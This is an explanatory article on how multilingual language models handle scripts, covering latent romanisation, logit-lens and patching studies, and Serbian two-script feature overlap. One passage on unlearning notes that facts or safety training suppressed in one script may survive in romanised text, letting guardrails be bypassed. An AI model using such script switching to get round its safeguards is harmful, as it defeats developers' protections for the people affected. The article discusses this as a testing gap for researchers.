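# Latent romanisation and cross-script leakage in multilingual language models

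## What separates a language from its script, and how does a model handle both?

Large language models learn dozens of languages from text, and many of those languages have more than one written form. Hindi, for example, is conventionally written in Devanagari, but people also write it in Latin letters on phones and social media. A model that has learned Hindi can usually read and write both. Researchers have described two phenomena that concern how models do this, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Latent romanisation occurs when pieces of a word's Latin-letter form appear inside a model before it writes the word in another script. Cross-script leakage occurs when a language, fact or habit that somebody has suppressed in one script survives in another.

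The word for "door" shows how much can vary while the word stays the same.

| Written form | Language | Script | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| दरवाज़ा | Hindi | Devanagari | a dot under ज marks the sound z |
| दरवाजा | Hindi | Devanagari | no dot |
| darvāzā | Hindi | Latin | scholarly, with a bar over each long vowel |
| darwaza, darvaza, darvaaza | Hindi | Latin | informal, no fixed rule |
| دروازہ | Urdu | Perso-Arabic | short vowels left out |
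| दरवाजा | Marathi | Devanagari | same letters as the undotted Hindi form |

Rekhta Dictionary's *meaning of darvaaza* lists the word's Devanagari, Perso-Arabic and Latin forms and gives its origin as Persian. The title of Taj and Caldwell's introduction to the Urdu alphabet, *Darvazah*, is another Latin spelling of the word. The Marathi row comes from Wiktionary's *दरवाजा*, which has entries for the same spelling in two languages, with slightly different pronunciations.

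A language is a vocabulary and a grammar. A script, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari, is "a collection of letters and other written signs", as the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) defines it. Spelling is the choice a writer still has once the language and script are fixed. Software has treated the three separately for years. *RFC 5646 Language Tags* (Phillips and Davis, 2009), which sets out rules for labelling text on the internet, gives language, script and spelling variant their own slots. For example, "sr-Latn" means Serbian in Latin letters, and "de-CH-1996" means German as written in Switzerland, in the spelling of the 1996 reform. The Serbian label goes back to a short form, Everson's *I approve the registration of sr-Latn (Serbian in Latin script)* (2003), which justifies it on the practical grounds that people looking up Serbian material need to get one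 script at a time.

Transliteration rewrites text in another script without translating it, and romanisation is transliteration into Latin letters. "Aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") is still Hindi, even though it is written in Latin letters. Scholars use romanisation schemes that a reader can reverse letter by letter, but people typing on a phone mostly don't. They write d for both द and ड, which are different consonants, and spell vowels by ear, so a Hindi word can have half a dozen Latin spellings, and two different words can share one.

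Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, and most readers manage both. Arabic speakers often type in Latin letters, a habit known as Arabizi. Latin letters also dominate much informal writing in Hindi. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from *Script Gap* (2025) showing that romanised text made up 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages in a collection of patients' WhatsApp chats. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which 93.17% of Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters and 2.93% in Devanagari, though that study looked at posts mixing Hindi with English, which probably raised the Latin share.

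Several languages can also share one script. Devanagari is used for Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, and Cyrillic for Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian. So neither the language of a text nor its script determines the other.

A model can get the language right but the script wrong, or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to turn 142 English exchanges into romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. For Telugu, Google's Gemini 2.5-flash used the right language but lapsed into Telugu script in 24 of the 142 responses. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B never did that, but in 16 responses it returned the English source word for word, which is in the right script but the wrong language.

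Both written forms reach a model through its training text. Some romanised Hindi comes from ordinary web pages, and developers now add more on purpose. The pipeline in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) translates English documents into Indian languages in their native scripts, then uses another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, to romanise part of the output in twelve of those languages. Translating directly from English into romanised text had produced more invented content and more leftover English. Because the romanised documents are copies of native-script ones, the training data can contain the same fact in both scripts.

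A model trained on both forms can still perform worse on one of them. *Script Gap* tested five models on health questions with identical content in the two scripts. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 5.4 percentage points lower when the questions were romanised.

### From letters to tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list. Developers build the list by counting how often strings appear in sample text. A frequent string gets its own entry, while a rarer word is made up of several entries. English "door" is normally one token. "Darwaza" might be split into "dar", "wa" and "za", and दरवाज़ा into single characters or short groups of characters. The exact splits vary by model.

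The Latin and Devanagari forms have no characters in common, so they can't share tokens. Two versions of a whole page of Hindi share little beyond spaces, some digits and punctuation, and perhaps a few English names. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration in language technology, describes this as a "script barrier", because models carry knowledge from one language to another partly through strings the languages share. Romanised Hindi does share tokens with English, but the "dar" in "darwaza" may be the same token that starts an unrelated English word. And because "darwaza" and "darvaza" can split differently, even the Latin form has no single sequence of tokens.

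Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. "Darwaza" is 7 bytes long, while दरवाज़ा is 21 if the dot is encoded as a separate character. Many tokenisers start from bytes and join the ones that often occur next to each other. If a script was rare in the sample text, the tokeniser joins fewer of its bytes, and a token may be only part of a character, which can't be printed on its own. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latin Substrate* that Llama-2, an open model from Meta, has whole tokens for Devanagari characters, whereas the later Llama-3 splits them into byte-level pieces.

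Splitting text into many tokens makes a model slower and more expensive to run, because it performs a round of computation for every token. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that tokenisers built mostly on English can need up to 15 times as many tokens for the same content in another language. Jayakumar and colleagues review work reporting that romanising the text can cut the count by a factor of two to four. Splitting also makes a model's internal workings harder to study, because fragments of letters are hard to read.

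### The running internal state

Each token number selects a vector, a long list of numbers, from a table the model learned in training. This vector is the model's initial internal state at that position in the text. The two forms of "door" select different rows of the table, and nothing in the table marks them as the same word. The model must learn any connection between them in training, and that connection must appear in later processing.

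That processing happens in layers, one after another. Among the models that researchers have examined for script effects, Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. Every layer reads the current states and adds something to them. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this step in *RomanLens*, which can be shortened to:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + a_i^{(j)}$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $a_i^{(j)}$ is what layer $j$ adds there, which it computes from the previous layer's states at positions 1 to $i$. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a block of neurons then works on each position separately. The plus sign means that each layer adds to the state it receives and passes on the sum. This sum always has the same length, so the states after layers 10 and 30 are the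 same kind of object.

After the last layer, $k$, the model multiplies the state by a matrix $U$ that has one row for every token on the list:

$$z_i = U h_i^{(k)}, \qquad P(\text{next token} = t) \propto \exp(z_{i,t})$$

The product gives each token a score, and the exponential step (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

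Saji and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B a prompt consisting of the French word "porte" followed by the label "हिन्दी:" ("Hindi"). The first token of दरवाज़ा then competes with the first tokens of its romanisation, "darwaza", and the English "door". The output stage has no separate setting for language or script. A model writes in Devanagari when Devanagari tokens have the highest scores at each step.

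A Hindi sentence in Devanagari and the same sentence in Latin letters enter the model as unrelated tokens, and if the model writes an answer, the output tokens for the two scripts may have to be unrelated too. Between input and output, the model's internal states for the two forms could converge on a shared representation or stay separate throughout. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by feeding models the same sentences in native script, in Latin letters with diacritics and in plain Latin letters, and comparing which internal units became active. Different tokens guarantee a difference at the first layers, so only the later layers are informative.

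### Reading, changing and removing

The logit lens is the simplest way to look at an intermediate state. It multiplies the state after an earlier layer, such as layer 20, by $U$ as though it were the final state, and shows which tokens score highest. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, and it needs no extra training. Its weakness is that $U$ is meant for the last layer's state. The top-scoring token at layer 20 is what the model would write if it stopped there, but the later layers may not use it. Byte-level tokens make the results even harder to interpret.

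Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal values. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies internal values from the first run into the second, and checks how the second run's output changes. In an example from Saji and colleagues, the first prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "elephant" into Italian, and the second asks it to translate the French word for "sun" into Hindi. If copying the state at the end of the German word made the second run produce the Hindi word for "elephant", the copied values would carry the idea of an elephant without the instruction to write Italian. To compare scripts, the researcher can replace the German word with a Hindi one, written first in Devanagari and then in Latin letters.

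A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's internal state to change its output. Gurgurov and colleagues built theirs from 900 pairs of sentences, each with the same content in native script and in Latin letters. At every layer, they averaged the states for the Latin versions, subtracted the average for the native versions and scaled the difference to length one. Because the content matches, the subtraction should cancel much of what relates to meaning and leave mostly what relates to script. While the model is writing, they add a multiple of this vector to push the output towards Latin script, or subtract it to push towards native script, without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

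Unlearning changes a model's weights through further training or editing, and is meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as a private address, a copyrighted book or instructions for something dangerous. Retraining from scratch without the data would be sure to work, but for a large model it is far too expensive to repeat at every request. Researchers do it on a small scale as a baseline. Cheaper methods train the finished model further, for example to give the unwanted answers a low probability. These methods need examples of what to forget, and those examples are always written in a particular script.

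Suppose a developer wants a model to forget where a certain man lives, and trains it on questions and answers in Devanagari until it no longer gives the address. If the training destroyed the association between the man and the address, the same question should also fail in Latin letters. But the training may only have broken the path from Devanagari tokens to that association, or made the model unlikely to spell the answer in Devanagari. Someone who types Hindi in Latin letters, as most of those WhatsApp patients did, might then still get the address. A developer who tests only in Devanagari cannot tell these cases apart. Jayakumar and colleagues raise a related worry that text in a second script can get around safety guardrails that developers trained on formal scripts.

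A developer who tried to switch off Hindi by blocking Devanagari tokens would also block Marathi and Nepali written in that script, but would not block romanised Hindi words such as "darwaza". If a model stops using a language or a fact in one script, the developer may have removed the language or fact itself, or only one way of writing it.

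## Do models pass through Latin letters before writing another script?

Saji and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the intermediate layers of Llama-2 7B as it translated the French "porte" into the Hindi दरवाज़ा. Between layers 20 and 29 of the model's 32, Latin-letter fragments of "darwaza" appeared intermittently, including "aza", "azz", "w" and "j", before Devanagari characters replaced them. They called this latent romanisation. They propose that romanised forms act as a bridge between the middle layers, where processing depends little on any one language, and the last layers, where the model selects actual words.

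To find out how common this is, the researchers tested Gemma-2 9B (base and instruction-tuned), Llama-2 7B and 13B, and Mistral-7B, all trained mostly on English text. They counted romanised pieces in seven languages (Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese) and looked only at single examples in Greek, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic. The romanised spellings came from software, which for the five Indian languages imitated the way people actually type.

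Every task had a one-word answer. In the translation task, the prompt gave five solved examples and then a new word to translate. The repetition task had the same layout, but the model only had to copy the word. In the cloze task, the model filled a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that grows in gardens and is given as a gift. Each average covers more than 100 samples.

### Counting the romanised pieces

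Saji and colleagues treated each token of a word as a separate step. They applied the logit lens to the last ten layers, where they had seen readable romanised text, and checked whether any piece of the romanised word had a probability above 0.1, a threshold they chose after also trying 0.05 and 0.01. The pieces that count depend on the step, as with the Hindi word for "fish", romanised as "machli".

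| Step in writing मछली | Pieces that count | From "machli" |
|---|---|---|
| First token | the word and its beginnings, with or without a space in front | m, ma, mac and so on: 12 strings |
| Middle tokens | any unbroken run of letters | a, ch, hl, achl and so on: 21 strings |
| Last token | the word and its endings | i, li, hli and so on: 6 strings |

A string also has to exist as a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the real sets are smaller. A step counts as romanised at a given layer if the most probable eligible piece passes the threshold there. Suppose word $i$ takes $T_i$ steps, and $k_i$ of them count at layer $l$. The latent fraction of that layer is the average share of romanised steps over all $N$ words:

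$$\mathrm{LF}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k_1}{T_1} + \frac{k_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{k_N}{T_N}\right)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a model writes मछली in three tokens, म, छ and ली. At layer 25, the most probable romanised pieces are "ma" at 0.01, "ch" at 0.06 and "li" at 0.34. Only "li" passes the threshold of 0.1, so the word scores 1/3. Now add four more words, one with the same pattern and three with no romanised pieces. If we count every token, the latent fraction of layer 25 is (1/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5, or about 0.13. If we count only the last token of each word, it is 2/5, and if we count only the first, it is 0. The test also uses only the single most probable piece for each token. If "li" and "i" each had a probability of 0.06, neither would count, although together they exceed 0.1.

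### What the counts showed

Romanised pieces appeared in all of the seven languages except Chinese. When the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 translated from English, the latent fraction tended to rise shortly before the final layers. It ranged from 0 to 0.01 at the first token of a word and, in most languages, from 0 to 0.2 at the last token.

Even at the last token, in the layers with the highest values, roughly four in five words had no romanised piece above the threshold. The abstract says that intermediate layers "frequently" represent words in romanised form, while the paper's list of contributions says "occasionally". "Occasionally" fits the numbers better, especially for the start of a word. For the last token, Saji and colleagues also counted a word as positive if a romanised piece passed the threshold in any of the ten layers. This gives higher figures because different words can pass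 at different layers. The repetition task had the highest figure.

They suggest that the rise within a word occurs because the first token largely determines the rest. Once a model has written most of "machli", the ending is easy to predict, so the model may reach the answer a few layers early and hold it in romanised form until the layers that handle the native script. The repetition result fits this explanation, since copying a word is easier than translating one. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

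Another experiment had the models write the answer itself in Latin letters. When Gemma-2 translated from French into Malayalam or Tamil script, the right answer began to gain probability at around layer 40. When the target was romanised Malayalam or Tamil, it began one or two layers earlier. Llama-2 13B behaved similarly with the Malayalam for "flower". "Push", the start of "pushpam", and "poo", from another word for flower, appeared one or two layers before the native-script form did. But because the model had to write Latin letters in the romanised task, the result doesn't show whether it also goes through them when it writes Malayalam script.

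### Could the matches be accidental?

If the lens spread probability evenly across Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, each would get about 0.00003, so a score of 0.1 doesn't come from noise. But the lens could give a short Latin string a high score for some unrelated reason, and the string could happen to occur in the romanised word. "A", "i" and "li" are parts of thousands of English words. In the Hebrew example, where the answer was "zman" ("time"), the pieces that appeared were "man" and "an", which are both English words. The match is much less likely to be accidental for "aza" in the Hindi example or "Bab" ("door") in the Arabic one.

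As a safeguard, Saji and colleagues dropped a word if its romanised pieces overlapped with those of its English translation or its native-script form. This filter is strict at the start of a word. "Machli" and "fish" pass, but "darwaza" and "door", the pair in their opening illustration, both begin with d and would be dropped if they applied the rule literally. The filter is weaker in the middle of a word, where every run of letters in the romanised form is eligible but only the beginnings of the English translation can rule it out. It does not check for overlap with other English words.

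The appendices report no baseline for chance matches. One would be easy to get by counting how often pieces of another romanised word, such as "gandh" ("smell"), pass 0.1 while the model writes "machli". The last step has the fewest eligible strings yet the highest fractions, which is evidence against chance. However, many romanised Hindi words end in a vowel, and a lone "a" is enough to count as a match. Probably only some of the matches are genuine, and the proportion is unknown without a baseline.

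### The Chinese exception

Saji and colleagues suggest that Chinese differs because its characters represent meaning more than sound, and because models see a relatively large amount of Chinese in training. Either explanation could be right, but two more mundane ones are also possible.

The first concerns word length. Saji and colleagues' word list goes back to *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), who deliberately picked Chinese words that Llama-2 writes as a single token. A one-token word has only a first step, where the latent fraction is close to zero in every language. Saji and colleagues prepared their own translations and also used other models, so it is unclear how many of their Chinese words were this short.

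The second is spelling. Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin, can mark tones with accents, as in "huā" for 花 ("flower"). The paper names the program that produced the pinyin but does not say whether the accents stayed in, which matters because a search for "huā" would miss "hua".

Language models encode some information about how Chinese characters sound. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) reports that a syllable's opening consonant and the rest of the syllable become easier to decode in deeper layers, and that changing this information inside the model changes what it writes. Tone was much harder to steer, and text-only base models scored 51–57%, close to chance, when two options differed only in tone. So a model could encode much of the sound of 花 in its later layers without "hua" appearing under the logit lens.

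Pinyin would also be a poor intermediate step for writing Chinese, because many characters share a pronunciation and the model would have to recover the right one afterwards. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) compared comparable models trained on Chinese characters and on pinyin. The pinyin models predicted text less well, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty, where lower is better) of about 10.4 to 10.5, against 9.1 for characters. Shared pronunciations accounted for a modest part of the difficulty. This is a reason to expect less latent pinyin, but it doesn't rule it out, because a model's internal state holds far more than its top-scoring token.

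### From one non-Latin script to another

Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the same effect in transliteration. They tested the transliteration of about 130 Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters, then ran a similar test with Greek as the source. Neither the input word nor the answer contained Latin letters. The work is not an independent replication, because Saji is one of the three lead authors and the words come from the earlier dataset.

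When Llama-2 13B rewrites the Malayalam word "kaduva" ("tiger") in Devanagari, the logit lens shows "ka", "adu" and "va" at successive positions from layer 20 upwards, before the Devanagari characters appear. When the same model rewrites the Hindi "barish" ("rain") as Cyrillic бариш, the romanised pieces include "bar" and "ari". Such pieces appeared for all five target scripts, in Llama-2 13B and in four newer models, Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and Aya-Expanse (8B and 32B). Gurgurov and colleagues report that the latent fraction was consistently higher than Saji and colleagues found for translation, repetition and cloze.

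The task probably explains much of that increase. Transliteration is based on sound, and Latin letters may be the closest thing these models have to a phonetic notation. People also rely on pronunciation when they convert between scripts, as Gurgurov and colleagues point out. The increase doesn't show that newer models romanise more, because the task and most of the models changed together. It is also not entirely clear what Gurgurov and colleagues counted. According to the main text, a romanised piece had to be the top prediction and exceed 0.1, which is a stricter test than the earlier one, but the formula in the appendix omits the first condition.

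Tokenisers also complicate the comparison. Saji and colleagues list byte-level tokens, which Llama-3.1 uses for Devanagari, among the limitations of their method. Suppose a romanised piece is visible once for each character. If the tokeniser encodes each character as one token, the piece is visible at every step and the latent fraction is 1. If each character takes three byte tokens and the piece is visible only at the first, the fraction falls to 1/3, although the model may be doing much the same thing internally. The last token of a word may also be just the last byte of a character, by which point the character is largely determined. Llama-3.1 still showed the effect, but its latent fractions are not on the same scale as those of Llama-2.

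### Latent English and latent Japanese

The idea that a model passes through another form of a word before writing it predates RomanLens. In 2024, researchers asked whether models work in English. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 tasks such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese (花). About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese.

In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese character overtook it later and rose steeply in about the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70. The pattern held for translation and cloze at all three model sizes. In the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English, and Wendler and colleagues suspected this was because every Chinese word on their list had its own token. They wrote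 that the detour through English seems less pronounced where a language has whole-word tokens. Chinese in RomanLens is a similar case.

A model that passes through English also passes through Latin letters, simply because English uses them. Latent romanisation is the further claim that the target language's own word appears in Latin letters. The Arabic example from Saji and colleagues shows both. When Llama-2 13B translates the French word for "door" into Arabic, the lens shows "door", "gate" and "gates" from layer 20 to about layer 34. The romanised Arabic word "bab" appears around layer 36, and the Arabic letters come last. In that example at least, the model seems to settle on the language before the script.

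Models trained on different mixes of languages can form intermediate answers in different languages. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models on Japanese. Llama-2's training text was only 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English. Because many Japanese words take several tokens, the study multiplied the probabilities of a word's successive tokens at each layer. The intermediate answers were in English in Llama-2 and in both English and Japanese in Swallow. In LLM-jp they were almost entirely in Japanese when the whole task was in Japanese.

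Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic, and found that these too worked internally in their own language, wholly or in part. Models with a balanced training mix relied on it most. In one example, Llama-2 was asked to translate the French "préparation" into Chinese and went through the English fragment "prepar", in Latin letters. The newer LLM-jp-3 went through the Japanese word 準備 to reach the Chinese 准备, and Swallow mixed English and Japanese.

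So a model can reach one non-Latin script through another, with no Latin letters in between. The researchers tracked answers in whole languages and did not look for romanised Japanese, so "junbi" may also appear somewhere. Later work suggests the same. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports that Aya-23, an earlier relative of Aya-Expanse, drew on languages related to the ones it was translating rather than a single pivot language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model built to reason in Japanese whose top tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers, even on a question in English. A preference for Latin letters therefore seems to come from a model's training data, which a later section covers.

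### What the lens shows and what the model uses

All of these findings rest on the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the internal state lines up with the vectors of the output tokens. Until about layer 70 of 80, it did so only about 20% as closely as a typical token vector does, and most of the state pointed in directions that the lens does not detect. They interpreted the middle layers as holding concepts that lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data, and concluded that Llama-2 was not translating into English and back. On this reading, "flower" appears because it is the nearest label for the concept. "Darwaza" could appear for the same reason. The state at layer 25 might represent the sound of the word, or the Hindi word with no script attached, and Latin letters might be the closest match in the vocabulary.

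Different probes give different answers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several probes to the same internal states in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included the logit lens, the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, and a third probe that ignores the vocabulary and measures which language's typical states a given state most resembles. The logit lens leaned most towards English. In Llama-3.1, it still gave a lot of English at layers where the third probe already favoured the language of the task. The paper attributes this lean to the output matrix, which keeps a bias towards English even when the state itself shows less of one. The study did not test romanised text, but a matrix that favours English tokens might well also favour Latin-letter fragments.

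The tuned lens can't show whether models pass through Latin letters, because its training pushes every layer's reading towards the model's final output and may hide any intermediate step. Both Wendler and colleagues and Saji and colleagues avoided it for this reason.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then used both to decode the same internal states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on every prompt, while lenses fitted twice on the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. Yet in up to 78% of cases, the same underlying feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores, so the lenses were often decoding the same feature as different tokens. The plain logit lens avoids this particular problem because it isn't fitted, but the result shows that the language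 of a decoded token is weak evidence about the language of the computation.

Only an intervention can show that a model uses an intermediate form, and there is now some evidence of this kind for English. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the internal state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layers 15 to 17 switched 68–94% of the outputs to English. At layer 16, a state copied from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the same sentence. From layer 17, the same-sentence state worked better, which means it had begun to carry the content. Switches to other languages mostly needed layers 22 to 24 and worked less often.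 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B showed the same order at different depths.

This supports part of the 2024 account. An English signal has a causal effect in the middle layers, well before the model commits to another target language. But at first the signal carries no content, so it can't be the English word for the answer. The late stage also involves more than script, since Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, which both use Latin letters, separated at around layer 24 too, though few outputs switched.

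None of these studies has done the equivalent for romanised words. Saji and colleagues copied internal states between runs, but they did so to compare Devanagari and romanised input, which the next section covers. Gurgurov and colleagues call their logit-lens result a "decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence", and Jayakumar and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote RomanLens, describe the observation as "nascent". The missing experiment would suppress the pieces of "darwaza" in the layers where they appear and let the model continue. If the model could no longer write दरवाज़ा, the romanised form would be an intermediate step in producing the word. If it wrote the word as easily as before, "aza" and "w" would be by-products of decoding an unfinished state with a vocabulary full of Latin letters.

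## Does a model store one language or two when a language has two scripts?

Latent romanisation concerns the words a model writes. A separate question about reading is whether training has linked दरवाज़ा and "darwaza" to the same stored knowledge of Hindi or to two largely separate stores. The results so far seem to contradict each other. Saji and colleagues found that the same content produces similar internal values in either script. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) also reports this. Verma and colleagues found that the units most closely tied to Hindi in Devanagari are nearly all different from the ones tied to Hindi in Latin letters.

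### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Saji and colleagues took their method, a form of activation patching, from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), who used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether Llama-2 7B keeps a separate version of each concept for each language. While the model was translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese, they replaced its state at the end of the French word with the state from the end of the German word for "book". The model then wrote the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15 and continued through all the later layers. Starting later had no effect, because by then the model was no longer drawing on that word at the end of the prompt, where it forms its answer.

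They then ran "book" through prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and copied in the mean of the five states. The probability of the right Chinese word went up, as it did in six other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya-23. If each state had tied the concept to its language, the model shouldn't have been able to use the mean.

Saji and colleagues kept this design but changed the script of the copied word, using the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. For example, the receiving prompt might give the Malayalam word for "sun" and ask for the Italian, while the donor prompt gives the Hindi word for "elephant" and also asks for the Italian. The Hindi is written either in Devanagari or in Latin letters, spelled the way people type it. The researchers copied the state at the end of the Hindi word into the receiving run, from a chosen layer upwards, and measured the probability of "elefante".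 They counted every token that could begin the word or a synonym, and excluded pairs of concepts whose Italian words could begin with the same token. They repeated this for each starting layer, over 200 samples, to produce one curve for Devanagari and one for romanised Hindi. They also produced a second pair of curves from states averaged over several Indian languages, either all in native script or all romanised.

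The two curves in each pair were nearly the same. Saji and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, stayed below 0.01 in both set-ups.

That figure is a little less precise than it looks, because the paper doesn't describe how it was calculated. Probabilities listed by layer don't add up to one, so they need converting before a divergence can be computed. If each probability was treated as the chance of a yes or a no, then 0.60 in one script and 0.53 in the other would give a divergence of 0.0099, which is still below 0.01. If each curve was scaled to add up to one, differences in overall height would disappear, and a romanised curve half as high at every layer would have a divergence of zero. The curves are probably close, but "below 0.01" alone doesn't establish how close.

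The experiment shows that Gemma-2 extracts a usable concept from a romanised Hindi word, and that the rest of the model can use it as it would one from Devanagari. Saji and colleagues conclude that models encode concepts "similarly" in the two scripts. The survey by Jayakumar and colleagues changes this to "identically", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The answer was always in Italian, so the copied state could have carried plenty of information about Devanagari or Latin letters without it showing in the output.

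The result also doesn't show that the model has one store of Hindi. Dumas and colleagues had already found that concepts transfer between German and Chinese prompts and survive averaging over five languages. If all languages share concepts, one would expect transfer between two written forms of Hindi, whether the model stores Hindi vocabulary and grammar once or twice. A third curve, with the donor word in German or Swahili, would have been a useful comparison. If that curve also matched, the result would not be evidence about Hindi in particular. The evidence also covers only easy words. Dumas and colleagues point out that they tested very simple concepts, and none that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

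### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian is a cleaner comparison than Hindi. A simple rule converts Cyrillic to Latin letters and back, so there is no choice of spelling. Karne says that people use the two scripts about equally often, so a model has probably seen plenty of text in both.

Karne built 30 sets of sentences, each with an original sentence, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated sentence. Every sentence appears in English, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, for a total of 270. Google Translate produced the Cyrillic from the English, and a program converted it to Latin letters. Karne used five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

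Karne compared internal states using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Each dictionary had 65,536 features. For every sentence, Karne took the state at the last token, in three or four layers per model, and listed the features with a value above 0.1.

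The Jaccard overlap of two such lists is the number of features on both, divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the Latin version of a sentence activates ten features and the Cyrillic version nine, and seven are on both lists. Twelve different features are active, so the overlap is 7/12, or 0.58. The overlap ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. This measure is stricter than a percentage of shared features. With lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.58 means about 73% of each list is shared, and 0.28 means about 44%.

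Karne's average for the same sentence in two scripts was 0.58. Where Karne reports a separate figure for each script or direction, the table gives the mean of the two.

| Sentences compared | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Average of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Serbian paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
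| Serbian paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian, same script | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated Serbian, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated, Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Comparing a sentence with its paraphrase in the other script is a check against memorisation. A model might have seen the same Serbian text in both alphabets, but it is unlikely to have seen one sentence in Latin letters next to a rewording of it in Cyrillic. The overlap was still 0.47, well above the 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

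Karne also checked whether the tokeniser could explain the result. The two versions of a sentence differed in length by only one or two tokens on average, and this difference barely correlated with the overlap (r = 0.055). A separate multilingual model rated the two versions as nearly identical in meaning, with similarities above 0.95.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does. This holds on average and from 4 billion parameters up. In the smallest model, changing the script alters them more, with an overlap of 0.50 for the same sentence in the other script and 0.61 for a paraphrase in the same script. At 1 billion parameters, the two overlaps are about equal. So a model seems to need a certain size, or a certain amount of training, before script matters less than wording.

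The growth in overlap with model size is more striking after subtracting the baseline, which is the overlap between two unrelated sentences. The same sentence written in two scripts exceeds this baseline by 0.08 at 270 million parameters and by 0.44 at 27 billion.

The unrelated sentences give more direct evidence on whether the model has one Serbian or two. At this position in the sentence, the largest model shows an overlap of 0.21 between two unrelated Serbian sentences, whether or not they share a script, and 0.16 between unrelated Serbian and English sentences. This suggests that the model has a few features for Serbian in either script, but the difference is only 0.05 and is based on just 30 sentence sets.

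None of Karne's 14 comparisons pairs a Serbian sentence with its own English translation, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.65 comes from Serbian and how much from the meaning. If the translation also scored around 0.6, the features would mostly reflect what the sentence is about, and the result would be consistent with Dumas and colleagues' view that languages share concepts. If it scored 0.35, the two scripts would share a good deal that English lacks.

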